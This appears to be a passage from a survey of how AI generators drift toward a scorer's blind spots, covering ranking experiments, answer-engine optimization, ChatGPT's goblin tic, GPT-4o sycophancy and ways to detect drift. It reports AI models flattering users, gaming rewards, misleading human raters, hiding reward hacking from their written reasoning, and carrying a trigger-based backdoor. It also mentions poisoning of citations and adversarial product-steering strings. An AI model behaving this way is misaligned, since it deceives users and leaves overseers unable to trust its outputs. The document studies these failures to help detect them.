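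*Driving the Herd*, by Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021), separates the effects of competition from those of ranking errors. It covers 240 five-round competitions among 100 students. In some, the researchers planted a page at the top regardless of its score. For the query "barbados", where the searcher wanted the island's history, they planted a page about two pirates that annotators had judged irrelevant.

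In the competitions with irrelevant planted pages, the relevance of the students' own pages dropped sharply. In the control competitions it fluctuated but ended close to where it had started. This suggests that the drop came from students imitating irrelevant pages ranked first, rather than from competition for rank alone, at least over five rounds. When the planted page avoided the query's words, students removed those words from their own pages, although they knew that search engines reward them. They restored some of the words in the last rounds, perhaps because removing them had not helped.

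Copying of this kind could spread a ranking algorithm's errors across the web, but the copying is hard to confirm outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that some changes in real web pages resembled those in the student competitions, but it provided no direct evidence that the pages' authors were trying to raise their rank.

### Language models as competitors

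*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models of under 10 billion parameters and ran the competitions for 30 rounds. The models also copied winners, and their pages became more alike than the students' pages. When Google's Gemma 2 played all five authors, only about half of the pages in each ranking were still distinct by the end.

Quality held up better than diversity. Three people judged whether each top-ranked page was valid, keyword-stuffed or spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of the three judged the models' pages valid, compared with a scaled figure of 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' pages. The models' figure showed no clear trend in games with four authors and declined marginally in games with five. Telling the models not to copy each other slightly lowered quality in most rounds, possibly because the winning pages were worth copying.

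These models only read past rankings in their prompts. *RLRF* (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train author models on the ranking algorithm's feedback. The trained models outperformed those that relied on examples in a prompt.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the ranking itself becomes less reliable. In its simulation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked pages in six areas, including shopping, news and debate. A simple statistical model then picked the five features, such as length or the number of statistics, that best distinguished the top 10% of pages from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match the top pages on those features. This continued for 20 rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the pages' quality.

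Gao and colleagues measured how closely each page resembled the current winners on the chosen features and correlated this with the page's quality mark. The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. In three areas, they also ran a control in which GPT-5.4-mini rewrote pages to match randomly chosen features.

| Area | Change in correlation, copying winners | Change in correlation, random features |
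|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

So resembling a top-ranked page became a weaker sign of quality, and rewriting alone doesn't explain most of the change. But the correlations were weak from the start (0.164 in news, for example), and quality scores hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. This is more a warning sign than a case of drift, which would require a growing share of bad pages near the top. Average rank can't show such an increase either, because every page that moves up pushes another down.

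### When gaming and quality rise together

The competitions treat an author's effort as a single thing. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, separate it into quality, which users like, and gaming, such as sensational headlines, which users dislike but which raises engagement cheaply. Engagement here means clicks, watch time and similar measures. Their platform shows each user the most engaging item among those that the user is still willing to consume. In one version of the model,

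- engagement = quality + gaming
- user's benefit = quality − gaming/t + α
- creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming.

A larger t means users tolerate more gaming, and α is their benefit from an item that took no effort. The cost of gaming, γ, is below 1 and therefore lower than the cost of quality. Users leave if their benefit would be negative. Reaching every user is worth 1 to a creator, so no creator spends more than that.

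If t = 2 and α = 1, a creator can add two units of gaming with no quality before users leave. Each further unit of gaming requires another half unit of quality to keep them, so an item with four units of gaming needs one unit of quality. Gaming and quality rise together because extra quality lets the creator add more gaming without losing users. Immorlica and colleagues proved that the two rise together whenever all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort. With several kinds of users, this holds among items aimed at the same kind but not necessarily across all items.

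In the model, making gaming more expensive can lower quality. If gaming is free, a creator who spends the full 1 can offer one unit of quality with four of gaming. If each unit of gaming costs 0.1, the same spending buys only 0.67 units of quality with 3.33 of gaming. The researchers therefore suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming cheaper. But in this example, gaming also falls when it costs more, and the user's benefit is zero in both cases, so the lower quality doesn't leave users worse off.

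Users would do better here if the platform recommended items at random. Creators would then have no reason to make an effort, and each user would get a benefit of 1. That result depends on users being alike and on α being positive. When users differ in their tolerance, ranking by engagement can be better or worse for them than random recommendations.

The researchers tested the main prediction with survey data in which 1,730 Twitter users described tweets from their own feeds. Tweets with angrier authors tended to have more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.131 in the engagement-based feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers used anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality, but likes are also a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts likes.

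### Writing for answer engines

Answer engines such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity search the web and write an answer that cites a few pages. A publisher may get no visitors from the answer if its page isn't cited, and few even if it is. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source cited in it, while 15% clicked an ordinary result when there was no summary.

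Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing pages so that systems that generate answers use or cite them more. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, rewrote pages in various ways and measured how prominently the pages featured in generated answers. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), they found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics all affected whether a source appeared.

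Some of these edits can help readers too. If the shop adds a link to a real laboratory test of its kettle, both the page's quality and its score may rise. An engine that rewards statistics without checking them would score an invented test with a precise result just as highly, even though it doesn't improve the page. Search researchers call edits that don't reduce quality "white hat" and manipulative ones "black hat". Instructions to stay honest help, but they don't always work. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the rewriting model was told not to invent anything, and an audit still found fabrication in 3.4% of its rewrites.

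In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated the white-hat approach. Their system prompts strong language models to explain an engine's preferences, turns the explanations into rules and rewrites pages to follow them. They report that the rewritten pages gained visibility without making the engine's answers less useful.

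Other tests are less encouraging for publishers. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), most white-hat rewriting methods for conversational search had no effect or backfired, while conventional SEO still worked, according to a summary in Chen and Koudas's *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026). For their own study, Chen and Koudas put commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days in 2026 and recorded 468,037 citations in the answers. The table shows their results for home internet in the United States, the larger of the two markets they studied. It gives the difference in citations associated with five commonly recommended practices, first across all websites and then between pages of the same website.

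| Practice | Across websites | Within a website |
|---|---|---|
| Block of questions and answers | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data for machines | +7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster loading (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. The practices look effective because they are more common on websites that get many citations for other reasons. Within a website, pages that addressed the questions people asked did get more citations. A page whose best paragraph matched a question one standard deviation better had 15.5% more citations. That is useful adaptation if the paragraph really answers the question, but the study didn't measure page quality, so its results can't show whether the engines' citations were drifting towards bad pages.

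Publishers may also have less influence over answer engines than the advice implies. Chen and Koudas found that page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations of pages from the same website. Retrieval by ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%, and ChatGPT wrote new queries for every answer. In 46% of cases where it named a brand, no cited page supported the mention. These figures come from small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and may differ for larger ones.

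Exploitation doesn't always require a website either. *C-SEO Bench* describes earlier attacks in which researchers found strings of text that made a language model begin its answer with a chosen product. Anyone can post text on a forum, and Reddit alone received 13% of Gemini's citations in the home-internet data. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* cites a study in which about 30% of citations in answers to political questions led to user-generated content. Neither figure shows how many of those posts were written to be cited.

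## Drift in deployed AI products

Most of what outsiders know about drift in commercial chatbots comes from the companies that train them, because those companies keep the scores used in training private. Outsiders can study spam and search more directly, since anyone can collect spam or rerun a search query.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff checked its responses for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across a few of them in its metaphors. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

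A bigger rise in "goblin" mentions followed with GPT-5.4, and the mentions were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy". Its prompt asked for an enthusiastic mentor who undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the others.

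The prompt alone could explain this, since a model told to be playful may mention goblins without being trained to. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the scores of responses that did not, for the same reinforcement learning tasks. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score responses that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

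Comparing responses to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins come up more often in tasks that score well. But responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. In that case the scorer was measuring roughly what OpenAI wanted, and responses with creatures scored higher because creatures often accompany a playful style. OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was or what kind of scorer it used.

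### How the habit spread

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that earn it contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin metaphor.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such responses more probable, so the tic appears more often.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the tic even more readily.

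OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt, so the first three steps might have affected only that personality. The fourth step removes this limit because a fine-tuning example can teach a model any feature of the text, including features unrelated to why it was selected. The habit can then compound, as in any retraining on selected output, even in responses that the Nerdy reward never scored.

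Some of the spread probably happened earlier, during reinforcement learning, because the same network writes the Nerdy responses and all the others. OpenAI tracked the creature words over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Most goblins could still come from Nerdy responses. For example, if goblins appear in 4% of Nerdy responses and 0.05% of other responses, and both rates grow fivefold, to 20% and 0.25%, Nerdy still supplies about two-thirds of the goblins.

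The evidence for reuse comes from GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Other creatures, such as raccoons and trolls, had become tics too. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. We therefore can't tell from its use of these words how much the reused text contributed.

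OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

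The Nerdy reward is a well-supported cause, but OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without that reward, which would settle the question. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired Nerdy, but that change removed a prompt and didn't alter the trained model. The role of reused text is even less certain, and OpenAI writes only that later training "can" spread a tic.

It is also debatable whether the scorer had a blind spot. A growing share of the output contained the tic, but many of those responses may have been perfectly good answers. OpenAI concedes that one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming. Users objected to the repetition, and a scorer that marks one response at a time can't detect repetition across thousands of conversations. If the online shop's judge gave half a point extra for a joke about dragons, every description might deserve its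 mark, but a catalogue with 10,000 dragon jokes would still be bad.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

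OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

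An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while a user-approval signal scores the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The total reward for each answer depends on how the developer weights the two signals.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
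| 0.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

The scoring rewards flattery once user approval has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to user approval, each would look safe when tested alone, but together they would reward flattery. Similarly, OpenAI reports that the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

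Part of the pressure came from people. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and someone who has just announced a rash plan may well prefer encouragement to doubt. Reinforcement learning requires a score as soon as the model has written a response, so an automated scorer presumably predicted users' ratings. Even a scorer that predicted them perfectly could have rewarded flattery, which OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage. Better prediction wouldn't remove the blind spot in that case, because it would lie in what users approve of.

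OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was a poor reference measure because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model that has learned to collect thumbs-ups should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better.

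Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against good quantitative results and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

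The change in behaviour is well established, since OpenAI withdrew the update because of it, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI published this account a week after the rollout and called its explanation an early assessment. It said user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal or measuring flattery at successive points in training. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible contributor to a sudden change between two versions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether flattery had been building up gradually.

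### GPT-5's literary prose

In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, the Munich researcher behind the experiment with nonsense sentences, argued that GPT-5's literary prose was often incoherent because OpenAI had optimized it for text that language models rate highly rather than text that people find coherent. In GPT-4o's case, users had pushed the model towards flattery. If Heilig is right, GPT-5 is the closest match among these products to a generator drifting into a judge's blind spots.

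Heilig's rating experiment supports part of the claim about training, but the claim is unproven without evidence that OpenAI used models' ratings to train GPT-5's fiction. A model may write in a style and also rate it highly because both tendencies come from the same training data, even if no one used its ratings as a reward.

The Star reports Heilig's concern that a preference for nonsense could pass from one model version to the next, since companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work. The preference persisted across the versions Heilig tested. The use of models as judges could explain this, but so could a company's continued use of similar data and methods.

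Other explanations for the odd prose don't involve a scorer. An undated user post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, attributes it to temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The user reported that most of the problems seemed to go away with the temperature set to zero. But the user had also switched to a different version of the model, so it's unclear which change helped. The post is one person's impression and weak evidence for either explanation.

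Readers sometimes enjoy writing that critics find hollow. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o reduce each story to a premise and write a new one from the premise alone. They showed the pairs to 101 participants without telling them where the stories came from, and 67% of the ratings favoured the AI story as more enjoyable.

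The participants also chose the kitschier story in each pair, and they picked the AI story in 59.5% of ratings. That share was 85.1% among those who understood kitsch as emotionally charged writing, but 31.8% among those who understood it as bad art. Whatever definition they chose, participants tended to enjoy the AI stories more.

Klinge and colleagues argue that training on human preferences produces kitsch because it rewards mass appeal. The argument is theoretical, since they didn't compare GPT-4o with a version that lacked such training. They also warn that enjoyment is not a sufficient test of artistic value. A scorer meant to predict what readers enjoy would be right to favour these stories, but one meant to find original writing might have a blind spot if it favoured them.

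The study makes it risky to assume that ordinary readers would dislike GPT-5's prose because a critic does. It doesn't refute Heilig, though, because its stories came from GPT-4o, and readable sentimental stories differ from metaphors that make no sense. A direct test would have people and language models rate the same GPT-5 stories without knowing who wrote them. Even if the two groups' ratings diverged, researchers would still need OpenAI's training records to establish why.

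### Facebook ads trained on clicks

Training against a learned score can also improve a product on a measure not used in training. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on an ad they have written. Meta trained the tool's first model, released in November 2023, to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, AdLlama, which Meta trained to attract clicks.

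The scorer was a reward model trained on past ad tests. Before the tool existed, advertisers had often tested several texts for the same ad while keeping the image, title and targeting unchanged. Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as preferred. They then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model against the reward model. The objective included a KL penalty, and a length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. That tendency may have come from an error in the reward model, in which case the length penalty was a manual correction for it.

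Between February 16 and April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or a model trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for those with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6.7%.

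Because Meta assigned the models at random, this is stronger evidence of causation than the other product cases provide. How the gain came about is less clear. Advertisers with AdLlama created 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the other advertisers, without creating more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks could have come from its having more variations to choose from, even if the average text was no better.

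Still, the test provides a check that many of the laboratory experiments lacked, because it counted real clicks, whereas the reward model only predicted them. If AdLlama had merely learned to exploit errors in those predictions, its reward-model score would have risen without an increase in clicks.

Jiang and colleagues describe click-through rate as a proxy for purchases, which advertisers want but which are too rare to measure as reliably. Their main results cover clicks, views and the numbers of ads and variations, but not purchases or whether the ads were accurate. An ad that overstated a kettle's merits could therefore count as a success if it attracted more clicks. The researchers leave creativity and the variety of ads across Facebook to future work. The results also pool all ten weeks, so they can't show whether the advantage faded as people got used to the new style.

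The setup left little room for drift. Meta trained AdLlama in a single round on past data and did not train it further on the results of its ads. Advertisers also had to select each variation before any Facebook user saw it. Unlike El and Zou's simulated customers, advertisers normally know the product and can reject false claims. Jiang and colleagues suggest training future versions repeatedly on the performance of AI-written ads. That would keep the reward model up to date with what the generator writes, but any error about what makes a good ad could also compound over more rounds.

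### Why public evidence is thin

A company that trains a chatbot can search every response, compare the rewards and look through the fine-tuning data. Outsiders see only the finished product, usually one conversation at a time, so they might have noticed the goblins but could not have traced them to the Nerdy reward.

Goblins were also unusually easy to find, because a search for one word shows how common they are in each version. Even so, the habit developed gradually, without the sudden drop in a test score or jump in a training metric that would normally point to a bug, and months passed between the first count and the explanation. If a reward instead favoured confident answers with subtle reasoning mistakes, there would be no single word to search for, and many users would never know they had received a bad answer.

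Training can also hide the signs of a problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model about a small run, not part of any production model, that put direct training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Talk of reward hacking fell by 61%, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

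Companies also choose what to publish. A developer that catches an exploit during training can fix it without telling anyone, and has no reason to write about a run in which nothing goes wrong. In its account of the sycophancy problem, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but describes in detail only the one it withdrew. We can't estimate how often drift occurs from a handful of failures without knowing how many products companies have trained in similar ways.

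Published successes are also a selected sample. Everyone who wrote the AdLlama study works for Meta or used to, and they would have had less reason to publish if their ten-week test had found no extra clicks.

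## How drift is detected

A company with full access to its own training records can still miss drift, because drift raises the training score, which it watches most closely. In every medical and science run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or near the last checkpoint. In the two runs with the weak judge, the reference panel's score had peaked much earlier. An operator who waited for the training score to level off would have trained past the checkpoint the reference panel scored highest.

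Measuring exposure before training can suggest which blind spot a generator will drift toward first, but it doesn't show whether drift has happened. To detect drift, an operator needs evidence independent of the score.

### Hidden answer keys

The clearest evidence of drift comes from checking answers against a key withheld from both the generator and the judge, as in Zhou's self-play experiment. The judge's pass rate depends on the generator's accuracy a, the judge's true-positive rate TPR (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its false-positive rate FPR (the share of incorrect answers it accepts).

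pass rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

Suppose 20% of answers are correct (a = 0.20), and the scorer passes 97% of the correct answers (TPR = 0.97) and 90% of the wrong ones (FPR = 0.90), which is close to what Zhou measured after self-play. The pass rate is then 0.194 + 0.720, or about 91%, but nearly four-fifths of the answers that pass are wrong.

Before self-play, the FPR was about 0.65, which gives a pass rate of 71%. The rise from 71% to 91% therefore came from the judge accepting more wrong answers. If the FPR had stayed at 0.65, accuracy would have had to climb from 20% to about 83% to produce the same rise. The pass rate is the same in both cases, but checking the answers against the answer key distinguishes them.

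Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between the judge's report and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR).

The FPR can't exceed 1 and the second term can only reduce the gap, so the gap has a ceiling of 1 − a. In the example, the ceiling is 0.80 and the gap is 0.71. In Zhou's main runs, the gap was similarly close to the ceiling, at 0.735 compared with 0.791.

The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In Zhou's run with step-by-step reasoning, the gap was small because the generator made few mistakes, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The gap could widen quickly if the same generator faced harder questions, so it makes sense to track the judge's false-positive rate as well.

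This method is limited because most writing has no answer key. The online shop can check the capacity stated in a kettle description against its product database, but it has no database of which descriptions are useful, so it would not notice drift in usefulness or in anything else the key doesn't cover.

A capable judge can sometimes supply the missing answers. Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve each problem without seeing the generator's answer, then accept only answers that matched its own. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after self-play. This works only if the judge can do the task. In programming, a related method widened the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

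### A second judge

For tasks without exact answers, *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge as the reference. In its main medical run, GPT-4o-mini scored responses to provide the training reward for the generator, Qwen3-8B. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the generator's responses to the same separate set of prompts. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for scoring every training response but affordable for a periodic check.

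The proxy-gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score, and, as with the exploitation rate, its trend matters more than its size. On the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude, the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

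The paper also tracks the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. This measure catches errors that cancel out in the gap. If a judge wrongly credits ten equally weighted criteria in every hundred and wrongly denies another ten, the gap is zero but the overclaim fraction is 10%. Few errors cancelled in these runs, because the training judge rarely denied a criterion that Claude accepted. A list of the overclaimed criteria is still useful because it shows an operator where to start reading.

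Neither measure changes if both judges overrate the same outputs, as gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 did with refusals based on an invented policy. Picking a judge from another model family helps only to a limited extent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

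Kohli converts the average correlation r between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes. For k judges,

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, adding a second judge to the first raises the total from 1 to only 1.44. People disagreed about some of the sentence pairs, so these figures may not apply to clearer tasks.

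*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also finds that judges share errors, with ten judges providing about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed and averaged 0.24 across different models, so using different models reduced the correlation but did not remove it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge.

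None of these generators had trained against a judge, and such training can make matters worse. After Zhou's self-play, judges from three families all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. Divergence between two judges during training is therefore good evidence of drift, but agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Asking the judges a different question may reveal more than adding another judge. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues reversed its preference when it judged the same answers without the rubric.

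### Signals that need no second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the generator and the rubric. Suppose the shop's generator is normally given only the product data, while the judge's rubric requires capacity, descaling instructions and warranty. If the generator has learned these requirements in training, showing it the rubric should change its writing very little.

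To measure this, the researchers put the rubric in the generator's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable each response was under the same generator, with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

average of [log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it].

If a response has an average log-probability of −1.3 per token without the rubric and −0.9 with it, its gap is −0.4, so the rubric makes each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. The average gap across responses is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the generator's ordinary writing becomes more like what it writes when given the rubric.

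Within each of the four main runs, this gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two quantities that improve over most of a training run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the gap then levelled off or reversed, which gives an operator a reason to stop training.

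The researchers also tested the measure on larger generators. Across the three sizes they trained on medical questions with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's peak.

The researchers checked two ways the measure could mislead. Responses written with the rubric in view stayed good throughout training, so the gap didn't shrink as a result of those responses getting worse. Longer responses didn't explain the shrinking gap either, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped shrinking.

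The measure can't find faults in the rubric itself. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end, so an operator relying on it would have continued training. Yet the panel usually rated this generator's answers below the original model's on overall quality. The method also requires access to the generator's probabilities, which outsiders usually don't have.

Researchers can also search the saved outputs for habits that spread. Wang and colleagues planted one scoring error at a time and built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, outputs and visible scores from a training run. The agent compares early and late outputs, proposes a shortcut the generator may be using, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it began to spread. In the six runs where the generator had exploited the planted error, the better version of the agent dated the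 onset to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

This works because habits such as self-praise are easier to recognize in a trend than in a single response. But each of the six runs had one planted error and contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### How many outputs people should check

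Human ratings are the usual last resort, and the arithmetic of sampling limits what they can show. To estimate the share of bad outputs to within a margin m with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

randomly chosen outputs, where p is the true share. The worst case is p = 0.5, which requires 384 outputs for a margin of 5 percentage points, or about 400 to be safe. Halving the margin takes four times as many. Drift is a change, and the difference between two audits of 400 outputs each has a margin of about 7 points.

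The false-positive rate is harder to estimate, because only bad outputs count towards it. If 5% of the shop's descriptions are bad, a random 400 will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error could be as wide as 22 percentage points.

Auditors can find exploits more efficiently by oversampling high-scoring outputs, because blind-spot material ends up there. Suppose 2% of descriptions contain invented tests, and all of these score in the top tenth. A random sample of 400 would include about 8 of them, while a sample of 400 from the top tenth would include about 80. The second sample alone can't be used to estimate the overall rate, so the shop could draw half its sample from the top tenth and half from the rest, then weight each half's results by that group's share of all descriptions.

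*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human rating at random and tuning the judge on different items. Agreement on the tuning items can overstate agreement on other items. Wahi's judge, for example, agreed with people far more often on the 15 projects used to tune it than on the full set. Even without tuning, 80% agreement on 15 items has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

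Human labels can also correct a judge's pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a human-labelled sample and rearrange the formula above:

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

With a pass rate of 0.914, a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.90, this correction gives the true accuracy of 20%. With the FPR of 0.65 from before self-play, it gives 83%, so correcting with old labels can make drift look like progress. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing such labels between models by default, and a generator is in effect a different model after another thousand training steps.

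Even with fresh labels, the correction becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good from bad. Raising the estimated false positive rate from 0.89 to 0.91, for example, lowers the corrected accuracy from 30% to 7%. An operator with a judge this unreliable would do better to use the human ratings directly.

### Errors that people miss

These calculations assume that the raters are right, but training can produce errors that fool people too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long passages. They trained 7-billion-parameter generators with PPO, then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The raters didn't know which version had written an answer. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

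Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after training, but the model's accuracy barely changed. The table shows how often raters accepted its answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
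| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained generator, so they hadn't become careless. They missed invented statistics, selective quotations and consistent arguments with a subtle fallacy. Some faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote, and tangled code made the faults harder to find by reading. A developer who spot-checks a few outputs could easily be fooled in the same way.

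Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training does this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions never saw the passages. The generator saw such short extracts that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so what remained to learn was mainly persuasion. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators face the same limitation.

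Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three setups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the passages from the reward model and shortened the generator's extracts again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking didn't return, so the missing context alone doesn't explain the original result. They didn't repeat the human study. Wen's measurements still show that people can miss such errors, but they don't reliably indicate how often well-designed training produces them.

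Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a generator's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it was little better than guessing on the team's own generators.

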